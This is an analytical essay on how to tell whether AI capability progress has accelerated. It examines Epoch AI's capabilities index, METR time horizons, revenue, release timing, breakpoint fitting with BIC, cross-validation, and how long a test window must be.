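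Some of the new tasks are at the opposite end of their S-curve, where scores are still at zero. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A measure that stays at zero can't supply a baseline rate of progress, because any later improvement would count as an infinite speed-up.

METR's experimental "expenditure horizon" has the same problem, although it has no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People in the contest spend about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were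 noise. The estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. It may take another generation or two of models before anyone can calculate a useful rate from these horizons.

### Does capability have a scale?

Converting percentages to logits, or minutes to doublings, assumes that the new scale is the right one. Critics object that no scale is right. People can usually agree that one model is more capable than another, but measuring a rate of progress also requires that a step from 140 to 150 on a capability scale be as large as a step from 150 to 160, and nobody can compare the two steps directly.

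The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. A differently shaped curve would space the models differently. Stretching some parts of the vertical axis and squeezing others can turn any frontier that keeps rising into a straight line. If a frontier gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, its rate in points has doubled, but capability has grown at the same rate if each later point represents half as much capability as each earlier one.

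Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's time-horizon measure is uneven. He reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

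A second measure may not answer the objection, because it could be uneven in the same place. *METR Time Horizons* checks METR's finding of faster progress from 2024 against the ECI, and the two agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. But both measures rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If researchers introduced more tests of reasoning at about the same time, and those tests separate reasoning models unusually sharply, steady progress could look like acceleration on both scales.

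A prediction that the ECI will rise twice as fast can be tested without settling what capability is, because it is a claim only about the index. Changing the index's unit would not change the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Only stretching some parts of the scale more than others could make a steady pace look like a speed-up.

Dividing one rate of progress by another measures a speed-up only if both rates come from the same scale. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of the ECI, against 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index. Their ratio is 1.17, but it compares two indices over two periods. In Epoch AI's table, the step from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 works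 out at 14.9 points a year, so the later starting date alone seems to explain over a third of the gap.

The tasks in a set can also change while the set's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. The two gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but in logits the gain on the longer tasks is larger, at 1.3 against 1.0. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents got better. If they now give them harder work, these figures understate the progress.

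Once the scale is fixed, one can calculate how uneven it would have to be for steady progress to look like a speed-up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. For the pace to have been constant, each point above about 137, where the faster trend begins, would have to represent only 43% as much capability as each point below. Such a large distortion is possible but unlikely in a scale built to have even spacing. A mild distortion would be enough to explain an apparent acceleration of 1.17x, and nobody could rule that out.

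Comparing companies should also help distinguish a fault in the scale from a real speed-up. If the scale has a kink at 137, each company's models will appear to speed up when they cross 137, whenever that happens. If progress itself accelerated, companies at different levels should speed up at around the same date. Companies that are behind can catch up by copying known methods, which complicates the comparison, but speed-ups at the same score on different dates would be a strong sign of a fault in the scale.

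The conclusion should also hold on other plausible scales. In Lee's figures, the horizon went from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a doubling every 6.3 months, and then to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months. Fithian finds that over most of the range from 4 to 40 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. So the slower period probably brought even less progress than the horizons suggest, and correcting the scale makes the acceleration larger. By contrast, the jump at Claude Opus 4.6 disappears when the horizon is measured at 80% success instead of 50%.

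This supports the modest claim that progress became faster on several scales that are unlikely to be distorted in the same way, provided someone has checked more than one. It still doesn't give "AI is twice as capable" a meaning.

### Four measures compared

The ECI, Anthropic's AECI, METR's time horizons and company revenue fail in different ways.

| Measure | Coverage | Lag | Ceiling | Ease of gaming |
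|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks and companies, with a lean towards mathematics and reasoning | Needs public access or published results, so it misses unreleased models | Moves up when Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks | Moderate, since developers can train for well-known tests |
| AECI | Hundreds of benchmarks, with Anthropic's unreleased models | Short for Anthropic's own progress | Moves up when Anthropic adds harder tests | Hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic chooses and runs most tests |
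| Time horizons | Mostly self-contained software and research tasks | Depends on when METR gets access and finishes testing | About 16 hours at 50% success in the suite METR used before November 2026 | Moderate, through cheating and training on similar tasks |
| Revenue | Whatever customers pay for | Long, because customers take time to adopt a model | None that matters yet | Easy to influence through prices, discounts and accounting |

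The choice of benchmarks in an index can affect its slope. Ho and colleagues found that on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores, while on GeoBench, which uses images, they did worse. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. If an index gains several coding benchmarks in one year, Anthropic's newest models will rise on it for that reason alone. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight. A careful judge would therefore repeat the calculation with only the benchmarks that cover both periods.

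The ECI's precision also limits how small an acceleration it can detect. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and that 6.5-point range is almost as much as the frontier normally gains in six months. A lasting acceleration eventually shows up in a trend fitted to many models, but a single score taken soon after a release can't settle a six-month prediction.

The AECI provides evidence early because it covers every model Anthropic has built, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* With the three unreleased models included, METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9x, compared with Anthropic's own earlier figure of 1.7x, according to Infobae. METR cautions that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

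Time horizons are similarly narrow. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

Naam compares these benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. On real research work, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap would barely affect a test of acceleration, since dividing every horizon by 33 lowers the line on a log scale without changing its slope. But he also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between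 June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, a benchmark could show acceleration while practical usefulness grows at its old pace.

Revenue avoids the dispute about scale because a dollar means the same thing at any level of capability. It also reflects work that no benchmark covers. But a company can earn more by finding new customers for the same model, and, as Todd's figures showed, a change in the mix of companies can make total revenue grow faster. Over six months, revenue is probably a better measure of demand and the supply of computing power than of how fast the newest models are improving.

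The ECI is the best main measure for a prediction of that length because it covers many companies and anyone can check it. The 80% time horizon is a useful second measure as long as METR tests the baseline models on the same tasks. Revenue becomes more informative over about two years, once customers have had time to learn whether higher-scoring models are worth paying for.

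## Separating faster progress from the timing of releases

The ECI frontier rises only when a company releases a model that beats all the others. It stays flat between those releases, even if unreleased models are improving quickly. A change in release dates can therefore look like a change in the pace of progress. This effect shrinks when progress is measured over several years, but it is large over the short period available to test a prediction about the next few months.

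### What a short window measures

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 contain eight record-setting models from GPT-5 onwards. Each rate below is measured from the previous record to the new one.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since last record | Gain (points) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | | | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.29 | 2 |
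| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 2.77 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 2.01 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.33 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.16 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 0.77 | 6 |

The rates run from 2 to 32 points a year, but the average from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is 16.5, not far above the longer trend of 14. From GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February to GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the rate was 26 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 1.9x over the longer trend. But GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.9 points below Epoch AI's trend line and GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it, so 2.5 of the 5.5 points gained came from moving from below the line to above it.

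The frontier then rose by 0.77 points in June and stayed there until at least 13 August, the release date of the newest models in the data. From 5 February to 13 August, it rose at a rate of 12 points a year. Adding sixteen weeks of data changed the result from an apparent near-doubling of the rate to a slight slowdown, even though the earlier scores stayed the same.

When progress is measured between calendar dates, shifting the window by a single day can decide the result. From 22 February to 22 April, the frontier rose from 156.22 to 158.55, a rate of 14 points a year. From 23 February to 23 April, it rose from 156.22 to 161.71, a rate of 34 points a year, because the later window includes GPT-5.5 Pro. This changes the measured acceleration from 1x to 2.4x.

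A launch that adds s points changes the measured rate by s/W, where W is the length of the window in years. The 3.16 points from GPT-5.5 Pro add 19 points a year to the rate in a two-month window, 6 in a six-month window and 3 in a full year. Even over six months, whether one launch falls just inside or just outside the window changes the result by almost half the baseline.

Starting right after a launch creates a smaller bias in the other direction. Records have come every 53 days on average since September 2024. If progress is steady at 14 points a year, the frontier on a random day is about half that interval, or one point, behind a smooth trend line, while on the day of a record it is level with the line. A six-month window that opens on a record day and closes on a random one should therefore show a gain of about 6 points, not 7, if the pace hasn't changed. This makes the 14-point prediction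 for the first half of 2027 a little harder to meet than its 2x label suggests.

Measurement error also matters more in short windows. Over the 28 days between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a one-point error in either score changes the rate by 13 points a year.

Revisions to the index can change which models hold records. In June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In the data that Epoch AI later published with an analysis of how long models stay in the lead, Fable 5 had 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29, so Fable 5 no longer held a record. By 1 September, it held one again. The rate from 23 April to 9 June is therefore 0 in one edition of the index and 6 points a year in another.

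The worst mistake is to take the two ends of an interval from different editions. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed the model at 152, up from 149.97 in the September data. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page has 155 instead of 153.31, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. The best score in the newer edition is 173. Subtracting Fable 5's old score of 162.48 gives a gain of 10.5 points since June, but if the top of the scale has moved as much as Opus 4.5's score did, 2 of those points come from the revision, which over five months adds a spurious 5 or so points a year to the measured rate of progress.

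A comparison within the newer edition is safer. Its frontier rose from 153 in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro, to 173 about a year later. That is roughly 20 points a year, well above 14, and a year includes too many launches for any single one to explain the difference.

### Clusters and counts of releases

Competitors often release models within days of each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). On 22 September, both companies launched models within hours of each other, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Part of the reason is commercial. AI labs time releases to keep market share, secure business customers or shape investors' expectations, according to Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner, quoted in the business magazine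 Fast Company (Sullivan, 2026).

When companies release models close together, months of gains can appear within a few weeks. In the 102 days after GPT-5, the frontier gained 0.29 points. It then gained 4.8 points in 24 days, as Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. The rate was 73 points a year over those 24 days, but 14.7 over the whole period from 7 August to 11 December. From the 24 days alone, an observer in mid-December could easily have concluded that AI had entered a new phase.

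Other clusters of releases barely advance the frontier, although they get just as much news coverage. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5.3 Codex set a record, by 1.15 points, which is about a month of progress at the usual pace. Mint describes people on Instagram who recorded where they were when Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, then called GPT-6 Astra a watershed two days later.

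Many releases are also cheaper or smaller versions of an existing model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) that differ in power and speed. They add three entries to Epoch AI's data on a single day, at 161.06, 158.86 and 156.21 points, all below GPT-5.5 Pro from April. Of the 31 models in the data that came out after 23 April, only Claude Fable 5 set a record.

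The launches of 22 September were of this kind. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* describes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as offering performance similar to the companies' previous releases at lower cost. Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5. Falling prices are a form of progress, and someone could make a testable prediction about them, but they don't raise the best capability score.

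Counts of releases don't distinguish faster progress from changes in release timing. Sullivan reports that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September. OpenAI's interval went from 46 days to 51. The time between wholly new flagships changed little at either company.

These averages rest on very few releases. OpenAI's 51 days matches the average of three gaps: 77 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, 56 from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, and 19 from Astra to Sol and Luna. Leaving out Sol and Luna, which are cheaper versions of Astra, raises the average to 67 days. Anthropic's faster pace may not have lasted. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. If no other flagship came out between Opus 5.5 and Fable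 5.2, that gap was 48 days, close to the old average of 46.

Including more companies in the count also makes it rise faster, even if no company works faster. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. Including at least 28 from ten Chinese developers shortens the interval to a little over six days. The article also quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who predicts a new model every day by early 2027 if the pace continues. That could happen even if progress at the frontier does not speed up.

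*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship releases from seven companies. The table shows these counts next to the ECI frontier's gains in the September data.

| Period | Flagship releases | Frontier gain (points) | Points per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 24 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| January to June 2026 | 23 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

The first row overstates progress in 2024, because GPT-4 had held the record since March 2023 and some of the progress that appeared in 2024 was made in 2023. The later rows are easier to compare. In those rows, releases rose from 24 a year to a pace of 46 (1.9x), while the frontier's rate of progress rose from 12.4 to about 15 points a year (1.2x).

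新智元 attributes the more frequent releases to AI systems that help build their successors. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC, quoted by Sullivan, instead credits a better understanding of what customers want and pressure from open-source developers. Both companies also plan to sell shares to the public, and Harrison Rolfes of the financial data firm PitchBook told Sullivan that they must first show that their spending yields repeated results rather than a single achievement. Each of these explanations would lead to more releases, so counting releases can't distinguish between them.

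### Held-back models and companies that catch up

A company may finish a model long before the public can use it. Axios reports that OpenAI staggered the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before releasing it broadly on 9 July. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic完成新版Mythos模型训练，Sonnet 5最快下周上线* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed June claim that Anthropic had finished training a stronger version of Mythos weeks earlier and might keep it for internal research.

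Suppose a company finishes training a model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last, and normally releases it a month later. If it holds one model back for three extra months, that model and its successor come out together. The best score among released models stays flat for six months and then rises 7 points in a day. Plotting the same models by the date their training ended shows steady progress of 14 points a year.

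A gradual change in the delay is harder to notice. If the delay between training and release is L₁ at the start of a window of length W, and L₂ at the end, the public sees W + L₁ − L₂ worth of progress during the window. The apparent acceleration is therefore

(W + L₁ − L₂) / W.

If companies cut the delay between developing a model and releasing it from four months to one over a year, that year's releases reflect 15 months of progress, so steady progress appears 1.25 times as fast as it is. If they make the same cut over six months, it appears 1.5 times as fast. If longer safety tests or government reviews stretch the delay from one month to four over a year, steady progress appears to slow to 0.75 times its actual rate. Progress inside the companies could then be a third faster than before without any change in the rate seen in public releases.

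The date chosen for a single model can greatly change the measured rate of progress. Epoch AI's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Using the release date gives the earlier figure of about 13 points a year for the step from o1 to o3. Using the publication date shortens that step to three days and raises the rate to more than 500 points a year. It also lowers the rate for the next step, from o3 to GPT-5, from 9.5 points a year to 4.7. The publication-date figures assume that the December version of o3 was as good as the one released in April, which is not certain. Even so, comparisons should use the same type of date for every model.

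A company that catches up with its rivals can also make the whole field seem to speed up. On 23 April, Anthropic's best model in Epoch AI's data was Claude Opus 4.7, with 155.93 points. By 9 June it was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48. Anthropic's best score thus rose at a rate of 51 points a year, while the frontier rose at 6. Of the 6.55 points Anthropic gained, 5.78 brought it level with GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani notes that Anthropic had not led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Claude Mythos Preview may also partly reflect catching up.

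This effect can raise the average rate of progress across companies without speeding up the frontier. Suppose one company is at 160 points and gains 14 a year, while another is at 150 and gains 28 because it can copy known methods. Their average rises by 21 points a year, which looks like a 1.5x acceleration if both used to gain 14. The frontier continues to gain 14 a year until the second company draws level, after almost nine months. That company then has nobody ahead of it to copy and would need its own discoveries to keep up its pace.

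### Preparing the data

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to see whether the choice affected its conclusions about the 2024 speed-up. The main conclusions held in all four.

| Method | Data used | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | Each model that beat all earlier ones on release | Cheaper variants and weaker rivals raise the count | Periods with many records carry more weight |
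| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants and new companies change the mix | Catching up still counts, since a model need not set a record |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Clusters of records carry too much weight | The frontier still moves in steps |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between one record and the next | More frequent releases look like faster progress | The latest stretch has no end point yet |

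Epoch AI and METR both usually count only models that set a record. This removes GPT-5.6 Terra and most other variants, but it keeps the expensive ones. Half of the eight records since GPT-5 are "Pro" versions. On 23 April, GPT-5.5 had 158.67 points and its Pro version had 161.71. The rate of 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro therefore reflects both better models and a switch from the ordinary version to the Pro version. The rate is 12.2 from GPT-5 to the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 21 from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. An analyst who uses named releases has to decide whether a Pro version is a minor variant, and on these figures that decision determines whether measured progress was slower or faster than the trend.

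Fitting the line to the daily maximum, instead of to one point per record, keeps a month with many releases from influencing the slope more than a quiet month. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are one data point each in a fit to records, but in the daily data GPT-5's score appears on the 61 days it led and Gemini 3 Pro's on only 23.

But more frequent releases still raise the daily maximum. If records come every six months and underlying progress is steady, the best available score is on average three months out of date. If they come every two months, it is on average one month out of date. Switching from six-month to two-month gaps therefore adds a one-time gain equal to two months of progress, even though research hasn't sped up. Epoch AI interpolates between records to avoid this, because the line between them doesn't depend on how many steps a company divides the same gain into.

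Interpolation gives 25 points a year for both windows around GPT-5.5 Pro, the one ending on 22 April and the one ending on 23 April. Without interpolation, the rates are 14 and 34. A one-day change in the end date no longer affects the result, but two months is still too short, and 25 is far from the 16.5 of the longer period. Interpolation also needs the next record, so it can't measure progress since the latest one. In September, for example, nobody using Epoch AI's data could yet tell how much of the flat summer was part of a steady rise towards the next record.

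The simplest way to reduce the effect of release timing is to use a longer window. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on the index changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a two-month window contains one or perhaps two records, and a six-month window contains three or four. A year contains about seven, so moving one across the boundary no longer decides the result.

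Dating models by the end of training would account for release delays more directly, but companies rarely publish those dates. Training also doesn't always have a clear end, since developers may keep refining a model until they release it. Outsiders usually have to use release dates and check whether companies have begun holding models back for longer.

Before accepting that progress has become faster, a reader can make these checks:

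- Take every score from one edition of the index, and note its date.
- Count the records in the window. With fewer than three, wait for more before quoting a rate.
- Move each end of the window past the nearest launch and recalculate. A lasting acceleration should survive the change.
- Compare like with like: Pro versions with Pro versions, and release dates with release dates.
- Calculate each company's rate as well as the frontier's, to see whether a company that was behind supplied the gain.
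- Repeat the calculation with interpolated scores once the next record is known.

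## Testing for a change of slope, with the speed-up of 2024 as the example

The test for acceleration is whether a line with a bend fits the scores better than a straight line. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it becomes a straight line when the bend is zero. So it matters how much better it fits, and whether it also predicts scores left out of the fit.

The best-studied case is 2024. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from DeepMind's Gopher at 104 points to Gemini 3 Pro at 154.

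### One line or two

A single straight line fitted to those 17 scores rises by 10.9 points a year. It lies above five records in a row in 2024, by as much as 6 points, and below six of the next seven. Random errors would change sign more often, so these long runs suggest that the slope changed.

The bent line has the formula

score = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − c),

where t is time and c is the breakpoint. Before c, the last term is zero and the line rises at the rate b. After c, it rises at b + d. The two parts meet at the breakpoint, so the line can change direction but can't jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for c. For each one, it found the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is the usual measure of how far a line misses the data, and then it kept the best date. This was 8 April 2024, with a rate of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, an acceleration of 1.85x.

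The straight line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the bent line has four. Extra parameters improve the fit even when they only follow noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for them:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n).

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 scores, each parameter adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the BIC, so the bend's two extra parameters add 5.7. The bend cuts the sum of squared errors from 237 to 138, which lowers the first term by 9.2. Overall, the bent line's BIC is about 3.4 lower than the straight line's.

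Epoch AI converts this margin into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the scores are 5.7 times as likely with the bend as without it. Someone who thought both lines equally likely beforehand should now give the bend a probability of 85%. This is respectable evidence, but a sceptic who started at 4 to 1 against the bend should still give it only 59%.

### The price of searching for the date

Epoch AI also chose the date of the bend after seeing the scores, which biases the test towards finding one. Even when progress is steady, noise in the scores will nearly always make the pace appear to pick up at some date, and a search over 5,000 dates will find it. If ten independent dates each had a 5% chance of looking like a break by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching 5,000 dates gives far fewer than 5,000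 independent chances of a false break, but still many more than one.

BIC penalizes the breakpoint as a single parameter, like any other, which may be too little for such a flexible choice. On these data, the straight line would score better if the search for the breakpoint were penalized as much as two further parameters.

One remedy is to choose the date for a reason other than the scores. The obvious candidate is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table also shows the results for this date, calculated from the scores Epoch AI published with its analysis.

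| Line | Rate (points a year) | Sum of squared errors | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.9 | 237 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Bend at the best date, 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 4 | 47.0 |
| Bend fixed at 12 September 2024 | 9.1, then 16.8 | 158 | 3 | 46.5 |

The fixed date fits a little worse but uses one fewer parameter, and it still beats the straight line by almost 4. The acceleration is again 1.85x. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the search, but it doesn't fully remove the problem, since people single out reasoning models partly because their scores were so good.

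Another remedy is to generate many artificial series with no acceleration, run the same search on each and count how often the fit with a bend outscores the fit without one by as much as it did on the real data. Epoch AI instead used a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 new sets of models at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. The fit with a bend had the better BIC in about 80% of these sets. A bootstrap measures how much the result depends on particular models. It can't show how likely a false alarm is, because any chance pattern in the real scores carries over into the resampled ones.

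The bootstrap does show how uncertain the size and date of the acceleration are. Epoch AI's 90% range for the acceleration is 1.3x to 3.1x, and its range for the breakpoint is March 2023 to August 2024. "Progress nearly doubled in April 2024" is therefore a fair summary of the best-fitting line, but it implies more precision than the data support.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. Only six of the 17 records precede the April breakpoint, and four of those date from before 2023, when few benchmarks existed. Epoch AI's range for Gopher alone runs from 82 to 110 points. Leaving out those four models makes the bend much clearer, with a BIC margin of about 16, and Epoch AI says that its conclusions hold without the early data. But the estimated size of the acceleration changes greatly. The frontier rose by less than a point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a fit that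 starts with GPT-4 gives an earlier rate of under 2 points a year and an acceleration of about 10x. That baseline begins just after the jump to GPT-4 and covers mainly the pause that followed. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much it sped up.

### Which line predicts later scores

A line that merely follows noise will predict new data poorly, so prediction is a stricter test than fit. By September 2026, Epoch AI's table contained five records that were not in the data for the 2024 analysis. The next table extends the straight line and the line with the April bend to those release dates.

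| Model | Actual score | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.5 | 155.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 |

The bent line has a root mean square error of 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the straight line. The actual scores come from a later edition of the index, in which Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.9 points lower than before, but that shift is too small to explain the difference. This is probably the best evidence that the higher rate was real and lasted.

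The comparison includes only days when somebody set a record, which makes the bent line look somewhat more accurate than it is. By 13 August, after two months without a new record, the bent line was 3.2 points too high and the straight line 3.7 points too low.

Cross-validation repeats this kind of check many times. In the expanding-window form, an analyst fits a curve to the data up to some date, compares its forecasts with what came next, adds one more observation and starts again. Each forecast uses only earlier data, as a real one would. The analyst then chooses the curve with the smallest average error. BIC is unnecessary here because a curve with too many parameters forecasts badly.

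Epoch AI used this method in its report of April 2026. The report improved on the breakpoint analysis by covering more than one measure and by allowing for gradual acceleration as well as a sudden change. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Between them were a line with one optional bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

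Epoch AI decided, before comparing the curves, to judge them mainly by their six-month forecasts. On the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In this report's terms, 2024 therefore brought both a level jump and an acceleration. The result held for all four ways of preparing the data.

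The forecasts weren't enough to determine the exact shape of the acceleration. Epoch AI checked each ranking by removing one observation at a time, or a block of days, and seeing whether a different curve ranked first. On any single measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one. A smooth curve and a sharp bend look much the same over two years, but they imply very different rates of progress over the next five.

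*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion using METR's results on individual tasks, mostly from models released after the bend. A steady exponential, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth and a curve that levels off fitted about equally well. But the steady exponential reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028, while one of the faster curves reaches it in November 2027. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the data hardly changed its initial assumption about that date. METR's data up to early 2026 therefore could not distinguish a constant fast pace from one that was still rising.

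### How long a window has to be

These tests covered several years, but a prediction made after a release usually concerns a period of months. How soon a test could detect a doubling of the pace depends on the standard error of the measured rate, which is roughly how much the measured rate would typically differ from the true rate because of noise alone.

Suppose that n releases are evenly spaced over T years and that their scores typically fall s points from the trend line. The standard error of a fitted slope is s divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their midpoint. For evenly spaced dates, that sum is about n·T²/12, so

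standard error ≈ s·√12 / (T·√n).

Setting s to 2 points is reasonable and slightly cautious, since the records after April 2024 scatter around Epoch AI's bent line by about 1.6 points. The standard error is then about 14 points a year with four releases in three months, about 5 with eight in six months, and 1.7 with 16 in a year. If releases come at a constant pace, doubling the window makes the estimated rate 2.8 times as precise, because both T and n double.

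Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year, and an analyst announces an acceleration only if the measured rate is high enough that steady progress would produce it just one time in 20. The measured rate would have to reach 38 points a year over three months, or 23 over six months. The table shows how often a real acceleration would meet these thresholds.

| True acceleration | 3 months, 4 releases | 6 months, 8 releases | 12 months, 16 releases |
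|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x (18 points a year) | 8% | 15% | 53% |
| 1.5x (22.5 points a year) | 13% | 45% | over 99% |
| 2x (30 points a year) | 29% | 92% | over 99% |

Three months of data aren't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. A test would miss a real doubling seven times out of ten, so failing to detect one would mean little. Six months is probably enough to tell, but not to reliably detect a 50% increase. Detecting a 20% increase would take well over a year.

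Even these figures are optimistic, because models usually set only three or four records in six months. The standard error is then about 7, and the chance of detecting a doubling drops to roughly two in three. An analyst can include models that narrowly missed a record, but several of them may share the same underlying model, so eight scores would carry less information than eight with independent errors. Uncertainty in the baseline matters less, because the rate since April 2024 is estimated from 11 records over more than a year and a half and has a standard error of about 1 point a year.

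Time horizons are about as noisy. METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, which implies a typical error of half a doubling. A rate estimated from four such horizons over three months would have a standard error of 3.5 doublings a year, as large as the rate itself. The errors are this large because there are too few informative tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and only some are near the limit of what a given model can do. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for frontier models in late 2025, so one or two extra successes noticeably raise the horizon.

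Ho and colleagues are more optimistic about how soon a speed-up can be detected. They simulated a sudden doubling in the rate at which models improve, generated benchmark scores for the simulated models, and applied the method behind the ECI to those scores. A search for a breakpoint then detected the acceleration within two to three months of its start.

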